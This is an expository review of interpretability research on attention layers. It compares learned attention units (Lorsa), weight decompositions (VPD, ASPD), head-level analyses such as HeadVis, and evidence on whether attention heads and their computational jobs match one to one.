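Suppose a learned unit's attention weights on three tokens are 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, and the tokens' values are 2, 0 and 1. The unit's activation is 1.58 + 0 + 0.11 = 1.69, and almost all of it comes from the first token. This breakdown accounts for the size of the values, so it is a better guide to each token's influence than attention weights alone.

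He and colleagues wanted queries and keys to have as few dimensions as the values, but performance fell as they reduced the number, and fell faster below the dimension of the original heads. For Llama 3.1 8B they therefore kept it at 128 and saved parameters by making groups of 128 units share query and key weights. Each layer has about 32,000 units in 256 groups, and 128 units are active at each token.

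A group has a single attention pattern, so it closely resembles an ordinary head with only a few of its 128 output directions active at once. He and colleagues still treat the group's members as separate units, because the members often do related but different things and sometimes have no clear connection. They also report that the groups' QK circuits are not simply copies of the original heads' QK circuits.

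Some of the units in Llama 3.1 8B help with arithmetic. For the prompt "36+62=", three units carry information about the first number to the final position. One is active if the number is between 27 and 43, another if it ends in 4, 5 or 6, and the third if it ends in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. Three more units identify 62 in the same way.

He and colleagues tested how readable Lorsa's units are on Pythia-160M, a small open model, using an automated method that scores how well a written description predicts a unit's activity. In 24 layer-by-layer comparisons with sparse autoencoders of the same size, Lorsa did better in 6, worse in 3 and about equally well in 15. Scores for both methods fell in the later layers. Lorsa's units are therefore no harder to describe than those of sparse autoencoders, and they also show where information comes from.

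Its reconstruction errors resemble those of sparse autoencoders trained on the same layers. Both tend to do badly in the same layers and on the same tokens, and their errors point in similar directions. He et al. suspect that both methods miss the same part of the computation, which researchers call dark matter.

### Splitting the weights themselves

Bushnaq and colleagues, most of them at the interpretability company Goodfire or the research programme MATS, decompose the weights instead of the activations. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices called subcomponents:

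W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … = Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ

Each subcomponent is a rank-one matrix that reads along one direction, V, and writes along another, U, much like a neuron without the nonlinear function. If V is (1, 0) and U is (2, 3), an input of (5, 7) gives a reading of 5 and an output of (10, 15). A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition. A remainder covers any difference between their sum and the original matrix, and training pushes it towards zero.

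Countless sums of this kind produce the same matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues look for one in which each prediction needs only a few subcomponents, and in which removing any of the others, fully or partly and in any combination, leaves the prediction unchanged. They train it like this:

1. They run the language model on a text. A second network takes the model's activations and gives each subcomponent an importance g, from 0 to 1, at each position.
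2. They multiply each subcomponent by a mask, m = g + (1 − g)s, where s is also between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the mask is always 1. If g is 0, it can be anything from 0 to 1.
3. They choose the values of s in two ways: at random, and with an optimiser that searches for the values that most change the model's output.
4. They adjust the subcomponents and the second network to make the output with masks closer to the original output.
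5. Further penalties keep the total importance low and discourage subcomponents that are important too often, since these may combine unrelated jobs.

The word "adversarial" refers to the search in step 3. Suppose one subcomponent raises a logit by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so a test that removes all supposedly unimportant parts together would miss their effects. The search would find that removing only one shifts the logit, and training would then have to mark both as important.

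The search also discourages memorisation. In the online version of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq and colleagues imagine a decomposition with a separate component for every training text, each of which reproduces the right output for its own text. These components would fit the training data perfectly without explaining anything about the model. Requiring each component to be harmless when it is switched on for any other text rules out this kind of decomposition.

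Because VPD splits W_Q and W_K into sums, it also splits the QK circuit. For one head,

W_Qᵀ W_K = Σ_c Σ_c′ V_c (U_c · U′_c′) V′_c′ᵀ

Here V and U belong to the subcomponents of W_Q, and V′ and U′ belong to those of W_K. Each attention score is a sum over pairs of subcomponents. Each pair contributes the product of the query side's reading, the key side's reading, and the dot product in brackets. For example, a pair with readings of 2 and 3 and a dot product of 0.5 adds 3 to the score. The model encodes word order by rotating queries and keys, so the full formula includes a rotation between U and U′ that depends on the distance between the two positions. The same pair can therefore matter at short distances but not at long ones.

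A subcomponent has one V for the whole layer and a U with a slice for each head, so a pair of query and key subcomponents can influence the attention patterns of several heads at once. In the second layer of the model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied, one query subcomponent matters mostly at verbs like "is" and "seems" when they follow words like "it" or "there", and one key subcomponent matters at "it". Together they make the verb attend to "it", though they sometimes connect a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

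The model has 67 million parameters and four layers of six heads. VPD split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, about 10,000 of which were still in use after training. On average, 205 are important at any one position. The table shows how well the model predicts text when only a given set of subcomponents is kept. The last column gives the point in training at which the original model had the same loss.

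| Version of the model | Loss | Equivalent share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant subcomponents randomly reduced | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The subcomponents add up to almost exactly the original model. But an explanation of a single prediction uses only the important ones, and a model that runs on those alone performs no better than the original did after about 12% of its training.

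To test how readable the subcomponents are, Bushnaq and colleagues asked a language model to pick the odd one out among passages that did or did not use a given subcomponent. When they ignored importances below 0.1, the subcomponents scored about as well as the features of standard transcoders, sparse networks trained to imitate MLP layers. They also repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many subcomponents available. The number in use stayed at roughly 6,500 to 7,000 (by a slightly different count from the one above), while larger transcoders used many more features. This is good evidence that VPD does not keep splitting broad units into narrower ones just because more subcomponents are available.

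### Jobs that need several directions

Researchers at Anthropic also want to divide attention layers into better units, but they object to how sparse autoencoders, Lorsa and a related method called multi-token transcoders do it. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) argue that units with only one output direction break up jobs that need several directions.

A unit with one writing vector can promote a particular token, such as "board" or "you", but it cannot carry out the general rule of induction. An induction head can copy whichever token followed the current one last time, so its OV circuit needs different output directions for different tokens. Kissane et al. found hundreds of features that each predict one token by induction, and He et al. list separate Lorsa units for induction on "you", on last names and on abbreviations. Turning "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "2" into "3"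 raises the same difficulty.

The narrow units are accurate for the cases they cover, and they may be convenient for explaining a single prediction. But a list of them doesn't show that the model has a general rule, and it may have no unit for a rare name that the original head would copy correctly.

Luger and colleagues expect a good unit to look roughly like an attention head, perhaps with a different head dimension. They hope most units will need only two to six dimensions, but think some may need nearly as many as a full head. One possible example of a larger unit is a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that selects answers to multiple-choice questions. It also helps with sentiment classification and dialogue, and in each case it finds relevant content that the model is about to repeat. Their best guess is that the head does a single job that needs many dimensions, though they have examined only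 a handful of cases.

The same objection applies to VPD, whose subcomponents also have rank one. Bushnaq and colleagues can reply that subcomponents are only building blocks, which they group into larger components when they tend to matter on the same texts. They rarely needed to do this, because most subcomponents were interpretable on their own. They also group only subcomponents that matter at the same position, and they acknowledge that this could separate the query and key parts of an induction head, which may never matter at the same token. VPD can in principle reconstruct jobs with several dimensions, but it does not yet do so reliably for jobs like induction, which attention heads are best known for.

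### Attention patterns that stay hard to read

Luger and colleagues also object that these methods simplify what a unit writes but not what determines where it attends. Sparse autoencoders keep the model's own attention patterns. Lorsa learns new ones, but its queries and keys have as many dimensions as the original model's. Its replacement for Llama 3.1 8B has 256 groups in each of 32 layers, which gives 8,192 attention patterns to explain, eight times as many as in the original.

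He and colleagues largely accept this. They write that sharing queries and keys raises doubts about whether anyone can understand the units independently, and they want to reduce their dimension. But they suggest that some jobs may need many query and key dimensions, since an induction head, for example, has to match many different previous tokens. They looked for pairs of Lorsa units in different layers that work together through queries or keys, as previous-token and induction heads do, but found none.

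VPD deals with this objection better than the other two methods because its formula breaks each attention score into pairs of subcomponents that a person can examine. The second layer of Bushnaq and colleagues' model uses 15 query subcomponents and 48 key subcomponents, which make 720 possible pairs, a manageable number in a small model. However, Bushnaq and colleagues found that most of the attention scores in this layer involve at least one subcomponent active at almost every token. Naming such a pair does little to explain why the model attended to one token and not another, unless the reason is the distance between tokens.

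### Error and robustness

A replacement layer can produce roughly the same output as the original layer but compute it differently. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders may have features the original model does not use, and Lorsa has attention patterns the original model does not compute. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that VPD makes fewer assumptions, because any combination of its subcomponents is a set of weights that the original architecture could have. They must still assume that good parts are simple and rarely used, and they say their measures of simplicity may not be the best.

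They also defend VPD's reconstruction error by comparing it with that of a sparse autoencoder. When other researchers replaced the activations at one layer of GPT-4 with the reconstructions of a 16-million-feature autoencoder, the result matched GPT-4 at 10% of its training. VPD covers every layer of its model and matches that model at 8% to 27% of its training, depending on the masks. The comparison is rough because the models are so different, but it suggests that large errors are a general problem with learned units.

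VPD is less robust than it was trained to be. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the change in the model's predictions with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful masks and 40.2 after 320 steps, so masking some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents completely changes the model's predictions.

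Bushnaq and colleagues reply that requiring perfect robustness would be too strict. Suppose 1,000 unused subcomponents each shift an output by 0.01, half of them up and half down. The shifts normally cancel, but a search that removes only the downward ones produces a shift of 5. This is a fair point, but such shifts probably don't explain the whole result. To prevent the search from exploiting noise in individual texts, they made it use the same settings for all 128 passages in a batch, and it still succeeded. They agree that the decomposition should be more robust than it is.

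The search also changes what counts as an adequate explanation. In "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Bushnaq and colleagues found six subcomponents that together raise this to 0.895 when they run alone. Some carry the information that "princess" is female, and the others detect "lost" and promote a pronoun. But when the search partly restored the other subcomponents, the probability fell below 0.0005. A set of 150 subcomponents kept it at 0.443 under the same test. The six can produce the answer, but they cannot counteract other parts of the model that favour different words. Bushnaq and colleagues think that much earlier research on circuits has the same weakness, because it never tested circuits against the worst combinations of the parts left out.

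### Cost and scale

Learned units require many parameters. He and colleagues' replacement for a single attention layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 512 million, more than 12 times the 41.9 million in the original layer. They give 64 million for the original, but that figure ignores the sharing of keys and values. Replacements for all 32 layers have over 16 billion parameters, about twice as many as the entire model, and most of their units are never active.

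Bushnaq and colleagues trained VPD on about 13 billion tokens, a quarter as many as they used to train the language model. Each step also requires several updates to the harmful masks and a run of the second network, which is wider than the model under study. They hope to reduce the computation the method needs, and suggest decomposing a model for only one kind of text when a researcher has a narrow question.

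A model with 67 million parameters is also less than a hundredth the size of Llama 3.1 8B. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) tests VPD on one weight matrix from each of three larger models and compares it with the paper's own method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD). ASPD links every weight component to a feature in the model's activations. A component is switched on only when its feature is active, and the active components must together reproduce the matrix's output. VPD's training relies mainly on the model's final output, which is a weak signal for a matrix with many layers after it.

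The table's readability score is the share of odd-one-out questions that a language model answered correctly. Guessing would score 0.20. For the editing score, Cao and colleagues removed the components that most affected a chosen feature and measured how far the change was confined to that feature. An editing score of 1 means that this worked no better than removing random components.

| | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen3 8B |
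|---|---|---|---|
| Readability, VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Readability, ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Editing one feature, VPD | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Editing one feature, ASPD | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |

In the two larger models, VPD's components were essentially unreadable. Cao and colleagues tried ignoring weak importances, as Bushnaq and colleagues had done, but readability stayed near chance. Adding a training signal at the matrix's own output helped only slightly. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to VPD, since it comes from the developers of a rival method, who trained on two billion tokens and decomposed one matrix at a time. Only the Qwen matrix belonged to an attention layer. Still, the results make it hard to assume that more computation alone will make VPD work on large models.

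ASPD gets its better scores without requiring that unimportant components be removable in any combination. Cao and colleagues found that this requirement had mixed or negative effects. Dropping it makes training easier but removes VPD's main protection against components that fit the data without reflecting how the model works.

ASPD, applied to all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small, also recovered parts of the indirect object circuit. In one known induction head, it yielded a query component for names and a key component for tokens that follow names. Removing the pair from the weights suppressed the head's induction pattern. The key component responds to a token after any name, but the task requires the token after "John" in particular. The decomposition is therefore too coarse in places, even though it has 442,368 components, compared with 144 heads and 36,864 neurons in the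 original model.

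## Whether heads and jobs match one to one

Attention heads are part of the architecture, while learned units need a second round of training and can have more parameters than the layer they explain. Learned units are therefore worth using only if heads are a poor match for a model's jobs. A job here means a rule for where to attend together with a rule for what to copy from there. The match could fail because one head does several unrelated jobs or because one job takes several heads.

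### What single heads do on ordinary text

Researchers often test a head on one kind of sentence and then name it, which reveals little about what the head does on other text. Luger and colleagues built HeadVis, a tool for examining heads across ordinary text. It displays passages in which a head attends strongly and splits an attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the attending position and one at the attended position. In May 2026 they reported on four heads in Claude Haiku 3.5.

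The easiest head to explain was an induction head that works on rhyme. In one poem it attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". "Gleam" had not occurred before, so literal induction cannot explain this. The features that contributed most to the attention score were an "ea" sound at the end of a line and a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then copied the line break, just as a literal induction head copies the token it attends to. Luger and colleagues also found heads that match words across languages, opposites, and family terms such as "aunt" and "uncle". The usual test for induction heads counts only exact repetition, so it misses these heads' matching.

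An early-layer head turned out to do three unrelated jobs:

- It attends from a line break to the previous one, which helps the model work out the width of the current line. Researchers already knew about this job.
- It joins the two parts of a year. The tokenizer splits "1776" into "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1".
- It joins the parts of a long word, for example by attending from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".

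These look like different jobs to a person, and Luger and colleagues tested whether they also differ inside the head. They collected the head's queries, keys and outputs for the token pairs where its output was largest, and plotted each set along the few directions in which it varied most. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in every plot. Few of the passages they looked at fell outside the three behaviours.

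This is good evidence for several jobs, but Luger and colleagues chose the line-width head because it is an unusually clear case. Even so, their first description of it was incomplete. When they tried every year from 1000 to 1999 in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor the feature pairs had suggested this limit.

By contrast, the answer-selection head may do a single job, even though it also helps with sentiment classification and dialogue. None of the passages that activated it most were multiple-choice questions, and its queries, keys and outputs formed a continuous cloud with no distinct clusters. The feature pairs behind its attention differed completely among the three uses, but each pair combined a marker of relevant content with a sign that the model was about to produce such content.

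Luger and colleagues then applied the head's key weights to the feature for "correct answer". The nearest features after this step were other markers of relevant content, so the head treats them as similar to "correct answer" even though they are almost perpendicular to it in the residual stream. When the researchers repeated the check on the line-width head, however, the nearest neighbours of a feature about years were all about years.

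The guess that this is one general job is hard to check without a description precise enough to test on new passages. "Finds relevant content and copies it" is so loose that it might fit many heads.

The last of the four heads mostly connects names of places, people and sports teams. It attended from "Knicks" to "Kidd" but not from "Nets" to "Kidd", although Jason Kidd is best known as a Nets player, so linking teams to their players does not fully explain its behavior. In a test sentence that listed countries and then mentioned Europe, it attended from "Europe" to "Zambia", the only listed country outside Europe.

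Luger and colleagues tested this preference for the odd one out on 185 sentences. Each sentence listed five cities and said they were all in one country, though one was not. In 98% of cases, the head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any of the other four. Choosing at random would have given 20%.

They also found the cause in the head's weights. A country's query had an average cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities, and 0.01 with the keys of cities elsewhere. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones.) Countries and their own cities have a slightly positive similarity in the residual stream, 0.17, so the head's query and key weights reverse the relationship.

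On ordinary text the pattern was far less clear. Some passages were not about places, and others mentioned places from only one region. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an apparently irrelevant "a". An earlier head had attended from that "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written Zambian features there. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" cut the attention from 0.87 to 0.08, as the rule predicts. But when the other 51 African countries were substituted, the median attention was only 0.27, so being a different country explains only part of the original attention. A head can score 98% on purpose-built sentences even when researchers understand only part of what it does.

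### How many heads do several jobs

Kissane and colleagues estimated how many of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small do more than one job, using sparse autoencoders trained on the outputs of the model's attention layers. For each head, they examined the ten features it contributed to most. In 14 heads, all ten features were closely related. They concluded that the other 130, about 90%, do at least two different tasks.

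A test that didn't use the autoencoder confirmed one case of a head with two jobs. The features of this head, in layer 10, suggested that it both copies digits, as in "Image 2/8" followed later by "Image 5/8", and predicts the random-looking characters at the end of web addresses. When the layer's heads were removed one at a time on sentences written for each task, removing this head reduced performance the most on both.

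The figure of 90% could be too high. The answer-selection head in Claude uses separate features for quizzes, sentiment and dialogue, and someone reading a list of them would probably count several jobs instead of one. Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed patterns at some levels of abstraction. The figure could also be too low, because a head with ten related features may still have another job. The estimate is best taken as evidence that multiple jobs are common in one small model, not as a measurement that applies to others.

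Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, divided heads in a way that needs no training. They used singular value decomposition, a standard method for writing any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces. For the QK circuit, it gives

W_Qᵀ W_K = λ₁ q₁ k₁ᵀ + λ₂ q₂ k₂ᵀ + …

Each q is a direction at the attending position, each k is its partner at the attended position, and λ is the strength of the pair. If a pair has strength 5 and the two positions have components of 2 and 0.5 along its directions, the pair adds 5 × 2 × 0.5 = 5 to the attention score before scaling. The OV circuit splits in the same way. Cho and colleagues treat the pieces as channels within a head and use a language model to describe the three strongest in every head of Llama 3.2 1B.

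In one head in layer 11, the second channel connects words about festivals with words for months, holidays and seasonal events. It makes "pumpkin" attend to "Halloween", and setting its strength to zero disrupted this attention. The first channel in the same head concerns places, including phrases like "from" followed by a place name, and abbreviations such as "NY". A researcher who noticed only one of these behaviours might have missed that the head also does the other.

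The descriptions of the festival channel scored 0.96 and 1.00 at predicting its activity, compared with 0.143 for guessing. But Cho and colleagues caution that high scores are weak evidence, because other researchers have obtained plausible descriptions even for random directions. Many of their singular vectors also scored zero. Disrupting the attention from "pumpkin" to "Halloween" gives better evidence, because it shows that the channel has an effect.

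A channel does not necessarily correspond to one job either. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) describes a toy model in which each singular vector came to represent one pair of features when the head had enough dimensions. When there were more pairs than dimensions, up to twice as many, the pairs with the highest attention scores each kept their own singular vector, and the rest mainly shared the weakest one.

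*Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) predicts that each feature a head needs to recognise corresponds to a combination of a few singular vectors rather than to a single one. Singular vectors on the same side are always exactly perpendicular, whereas the features may be only nearly so. Combining singular vectors would also allow a head to recognise more concepts than its rank. If this is right, reading one channel at a time would split some jobs and mix others together.

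The jobs described so far mostly occur at different tokens or in different texts, but a head can also do two things at once. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) studied how Pythia-2.8B completes sentences like "The Colosseum is in the country of". A head's output is a sum over the positions it attends to, so they could calculate each position's effect on the logits separately. Some heads attended to both "Colosseum" and "country of". Attending to "Colosseum" raised the logit of "Italy", and attending to "country of" raised the logits of many countries.

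Chughtai and colleagues called these mixed heads, but they defined the term broadly, counting a head as mixed unless one part of the sentence contributes more than ten times as much as the other. The two contributions are not fully independent, since earlier layers have carried some information about the Colosseum to the words "country of". One could reasonably describe such a head as doing two jobs, or one job, recalling a fact, in two ways.

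### Polysemantic heads without superposition

A head can be polysemantic without superposition, which is the usual explanation for polysemantic neurons. Suppose a head writes (1, 0) to the residual stream when it joins the parts of a year, and (0, 1) when it joins the parts of a word. A later component can separate the two jobs using this output alone. A head in Llama 3.1 8B can write in up to 128 independent directions, so it has room for many jobs that don't interfere with one another.

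A neuron writes in only one direction, so if it responds to both years and long words, it writes a multiple of the same vector, say (2, 3), in both cases. Luger and colleagues conclude that later components need other neurons to tell the two cases apart, and that this is superposition by definition.

Their conclusion about neurons is too strong if superposition means representing more features than there are units. In the earlier example with the activations (1, 1) and (1, −1), later components need both neurons to tell the two features apart, but there are no more features than neurons.

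The other information can also come from outside the neurons. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a neuron that responded to "it's", to "and/" and to phrases like "many of". No other neuron distinguished the three, but the model could use the rest of the residual stream to tell them apart. In another model, one neuron responded weakly to personal pronouns and strongly to the "m" in "diplomacy". The model used this difference in strength, predicting words like "was" after a weak activation and "acy" after a strong one.

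The strength of a neuron's activation can be enough to distinguish several features, because each output can depend on it in a different way. For example, if a neuron's activation x is 1, 2 or 3 for features A, B and C, and three outputs have logits of x, 3x − 3 and 5x − 8, then the logits are (1, 0, −3) for A, (2, 3, 2) for B and (3, 6, 7) for C. A different output has the highest logit for each feature. Both real examples come from one-layer models that researchers had trained to use few neurons at a time, and such cases may be rare in other models. They qualify the claim about neurons but don't affect the point about heads.

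Luger and colleagues do not know whether their line-width head involves superposition. They suggest looking for weights for three separate heads that each do one of the three jobs, and checking whether together they reproduce the original head's output. If this worked, it would also show directly that the jobs are separate, which clusters in a plot can only suggest.

### One job in several heads

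In attention superposition, one job is spread over several heads that also do other jobs. For example, a layer with two heads might do three jobs, A, B and C, in these proportions:

| Job | Weight in head 1 | Weight in head 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Each head's attention pattern is the three jobs' patterns, each multiplied by its weight and added together, and what the head copies is a sum with the same weights. The three rows, plotted as arrows, point 120 degrees apart, like three features in a plane.

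Suppose that only job A has anything to attend to. The layer does A's copying with a strength of 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1. It also does B's copying from the token that A attends to, with a strength of 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5, and C's with the same strength. These two unwanted contributions are negative, so a later function that replaces negative numbers with zero can remove them. Two heads can therefore do three jobs with little error if the jobs are rarely active together, but someone who looked at either head alone would find a mixture of jobs.

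Anthropic researchers built a toy model in which two heads had to reproduce the work of five. Training arranged the five jobs in a geometric pattern much like those of features in superposition. This pattern generally appeared only when each job's OV circuit was sparse, with most of its entries zero, probably because sparse circuits write to different places, so an unwanted negative contribution seldom cancels a wanted one. The toy model can mix attention patterns with any weights, including negative ones, which the softmax in a real head cannot produce.

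In other toy tasks, a model can do better by spreading one job over several heads. *Gated Attention Blocks* describes a task like completing "keep in" with "mind" and "keep at" with "bay". A single head also favours the wrong pairings, "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". Two heads can attend to "keep" by different amounts from "in" and from "at", so their combined output can favour the right word.

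*An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* reports a two-head model that solved its task perfectly with nested if-else rules. A head can follow such a rule by giving one kind of token a higher score than another, so that it attends to the second kind only if the first is absent. Luger and colleagues do not know how often real heads do this, because they have studied only one pair of tokens at a time, which does not show how several earlier tokens compete.

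All these tasks were designed to encourage sharing between heads. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, tests whether heads share work when the task divides into independent parts. The transformers predicted sequences with several independent hidden factors, as if every token carried one clue about the weather and another about an unrelated football match. The models represented each factor in a separate part of the residual stream, perpendicular to the others, and the researchers could derive exactly what the attention layer had to compute for each factor.

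Even so, the heads did not have to divide up in the same way, because the task fixes only their total contribution for each factor. Some heads specialised in one factor, some worked together on one, and some contributed to several. The arrangement depended on the statistics of the sequences, the number of heads, and the course of training.

A measure called effective subspace attention recovers this total by combining the heads' attention patterns with what their OV circuits carry. In a simplified version, suppose two heads attend to an earlier token with weights 0.6 and 0.2, and their OV circuits carry the weather clue with strengths 0.5 and 1.5. The total is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.6. A single head with weight 0.6 and strength 1 would give the same result. The total agrees with the theory, although neither head's attention pattern does on its own.

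This is the best evidence that training can spread one job over several heads even when the job doesn't require it. It also shows that a head with an unreadable attention pattern may belong to a group that computes something simple. But the measure requires knowing which part of the residual stream belongs to which factor, and nobody knows that for a language model.

### Signs of sharing in language models

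Language models often have several induction heads, and these can do slightly different jobs. Kissane and colleagues found this for two induction heads in the same layer of GPT-2 small. One mostly needs at least two matching tokens before it responds, as when "A B" predicts "C" because "A B C" occurred earlier. Its average attention to the predicted continuation was below 0.3 for a single matching token and above 0.7 for longer matches. The other head's average was already 0.7 with a single match.

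A test on real text confirmed that the two heads, which had looked like duplicates, do different jobs. Replacing the first of the two matching tokens with a random one cut the first head's attention to the continuation from 0.55 to 0.05, while the second head's attention still averaged 0.43.

A more general test uses units that learn to combine the attention patterns of a layer's heads in whatever proportions work best. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained 100,000 such units on an 18-layer model and compared them with a version in which each unit had to use a single head. The single-head version usually needed two to four times as many active units to reach the same error, and its units more often attended between tokens with no apparent connection.

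Jermyn and colleagues called this a moderate reason to believe in attention superposition. The result suggests that many jobs are easier to describe across heads, but the units that could use several heads also had more freedom, so they would probably have done somewhat better anyway. The fall in readability is harder to explain by this extra freedom.

Heads in different layers may even share some jobs. Jermyn and colleagues trained one sparse autoencoder on the value vectors of two layers together. At the same error, it needed only about half as many active features as separate autoencoders for each layer. They chose the two layers with the clearest induction heads, so other pairs might overlap less.

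He et al. measured the smallest number of original heads that together accounted for more than 90% of each learned unit's output in Pythia-160M, which has 12 heads per layer. About half the units needed one head, a quarter needed two, an eighth needed three, and an eighth needed more. Elsewhere they report that about 25% of units are spread over several heads, which agrees with this breakdown only if units that need two heads are left out.

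The 90% threshold is strict, so a unit that gets 85% of its output from one head and 10% from another counts as spread over two heads. A unit can also draw on several heads because they do the same general job. One unit that predicts "you" by induction comes almost equally from two induction heads in the same layer. Here the method has combined a narrow part of what each head does, rather than uncovering a job hidden in either.

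Bushnaq and colleagues went further by changing a model's weights. The second layer of their 67-million-parameter model has six heads, one of which puts around 60% of its attention on the previous token. Most of the others also attend somewhat to recent tokens. One query subcomponent and one key subcomponent seemed to be responsible for this attention to recent tokens. Both were important at almost every position. In several heads, their combined effect on attention scores was strong at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones.

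They then removed the query subcomponents one at a time and measured the layer's average attention. Removing this query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had strongly attended to them. Removing the contribution of this query and key pair from the scores on individual texts had the same effect. Removing any other query subcomponent had no visible effect.

The experiment shows that one piece of the weights affects several heads, but two features of the method make it less conclusive. A subcomponent can span all the heads in a layer without any added penalty, and training penalises the number of important subcomponents. If each head had its own independent tendency to attend to recent tokens and used it almost everywhere, the penalty would favour merging these tendencies into one subcomponent.

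The heads also seem to copy different things. Bushnaq and colleagues compared the parts of the stream that the heads read from when they attend to recent tokens, and found that these parts overlap about as much as random matrices do, or slightly less. They suggest that using several heads lets the model carry more information from recent tokens than one head could. If a job includes what a head copies as well as where it attends, these heads could be doing several jobs that share a rule about where to attend.

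Jermyn and colleagues have some evidence that a job should be defined by both where a model attends and what it copies. They trained one set of features without any information about how attention moves them, then let each feature use one head. These features were much harder to interpret than features trained together with their attention patterns, and they had higher error except when very few were active.

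Bushnaq and colleagues found the same query subcomponent in a second behaviour, attention to punctuation, brackets and line breaks. Most of the heads take part in this behaviour too, but at different distances, and one attends to such tokens much further back than the others. In a third behaviour, verbs like "is" attend to "it" or "there", and the query subcomponent has most of its weight in one head, some in a second, and almost none in the other four. How widely heads share a job evidently varies, even within one layer.

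### What would count as a confirmed case

Bushnaq and colleagues reported computation spread over several heads in April 2026. In May, Luger and colleagues wrote that they suspected such sharing but had "no confirmed example in a real LLM". Most of this disagreement arises because the two groups mean different things by computation spread over several heads.

Bushnaq and colleagues claim only that one computation uses several heads. They reserve the term "attention head superposition" for a layer that spreads its computations over a smaller number of heads, and say this may not happen in general. They described three behaviours in a layer of six heads, which does not meet that condition. A looser definition requires only that a job be spread over several heads that also do other jobs. Their previous-token behaviour meets this definition if that behaviour is one job, because most of the same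 heads also attend to punctuation.

Luger and colleagues want an example of a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any one head but becomes clear when several are viewed together. The previous-token behaviour doesn't qualify, because anyone who looked at the main head would recognise what it does. For the same reason, they exclude a group of line-breaking heads in Claude that produce something complex together but can each be understood alone. Bushnaq and colleagues' model is also small, which may matter, although it was trained on ordinary text.

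Jermyn and colleagues, some of whom also worked on *HeadVis*, had earlier reported "significant evidence of attention superposition". Their finding of lower error across 100,000 units suggests that heads commonly share jobs, but it doesn't identify a particular job that they share.

Counting jobs and heads probably won't show whether they match one to one, because the number of jobs depends on how finely one divides them. Induction could count as one job or as hundreds, one for each word it predicts, and the second count would exceed the number of heads in almost any layer. When Jermyn and colleagues grouped their units by the heads those units used, the group sizes followed a smooth curve, without the gap they had expected between many small groups for narrow jobs and a few large ones for broad jobs such as induction.

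To give a convincing example, researchers would therefore need to find a behaviour that no single head's attention pattern explains, and show that the combined output of a few heads follows a simple rule. They would also need to show that changing those heads together changes the behaviour as the rule predicts, and that each head has another job as well. Luger and colleagues would particularly like to find a job hidden in the weak activity of many heads, each of which appears to do something else when it is strongly active. Such a job would be easy to miss with current methods, because HeadVis starts from the passages where a head attends most strongly, and Kissane and colleagues read only the ten features most attributable to each head.

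## Searching a thousand heads and their combinations

If one job can be spread over several heads, researchers have to examine heads in groups as well as singly. Llama 3.1 8B has only 1,024 heads, but they can be grouped in far more ways than any computer could test.

### Counting the combinations

A head can affect heads in later layers but not heads in its own layer. The model's 32 layers form 32 × 31 / 2 = 496 pairs of an earlier and a later layer, and each of these contains 32 × 32 pairs of heads:

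496 × 32 × 32 = 507,904 pairs of heads

The later head can use the earlier head's output in its queries, keys or values. An induction head, for example, uses the previous-token head's output in its keys. Counting these three kinds of link separately gives 3 × 507,904 = 1,523,712 links. But the query heads in Llama 3.1 8B share keys and values in groups of four, so each layer has 32 sets of queries, 8 of keys and 8 of values. That makes 48 inputs per layer instead of 96, which halves the number of links to 761,856.

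Information can also pass through a longer chain of heads. At each layer a path can go through any one of the 32 heads or bypass them all, which gives 33 options per layer and

33^32 ≈ 3.9 × 10^48 paths

even if one ignores the MLP layers. And if the question is which set of heads produces a behaviour, each head is either in the set or out of it, so there are

2^1024 ≈ 1.8 × 10^308 sets

The number of pairs grows roughly as the square of the number of heads. Llama 3.1 405B has about 129 million pairs in which one head is in an earlier layer than the other. That is 254 times as many as the 8B model has, although the larger model has about 50 times the parameters.

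Most of these combinations presumably do nothing of interest, since two heads that use different directions of the residual stream barely interact. A search therefore has to find a small set of relevant heads without testing every combination. There are about 10^33 ways to choose 15 heads out of 1,024, but once a search has found 15 relevant heads, they form only 105 pairs and 32,768 subsets, few enough to test them all.

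### Testing one head at a time

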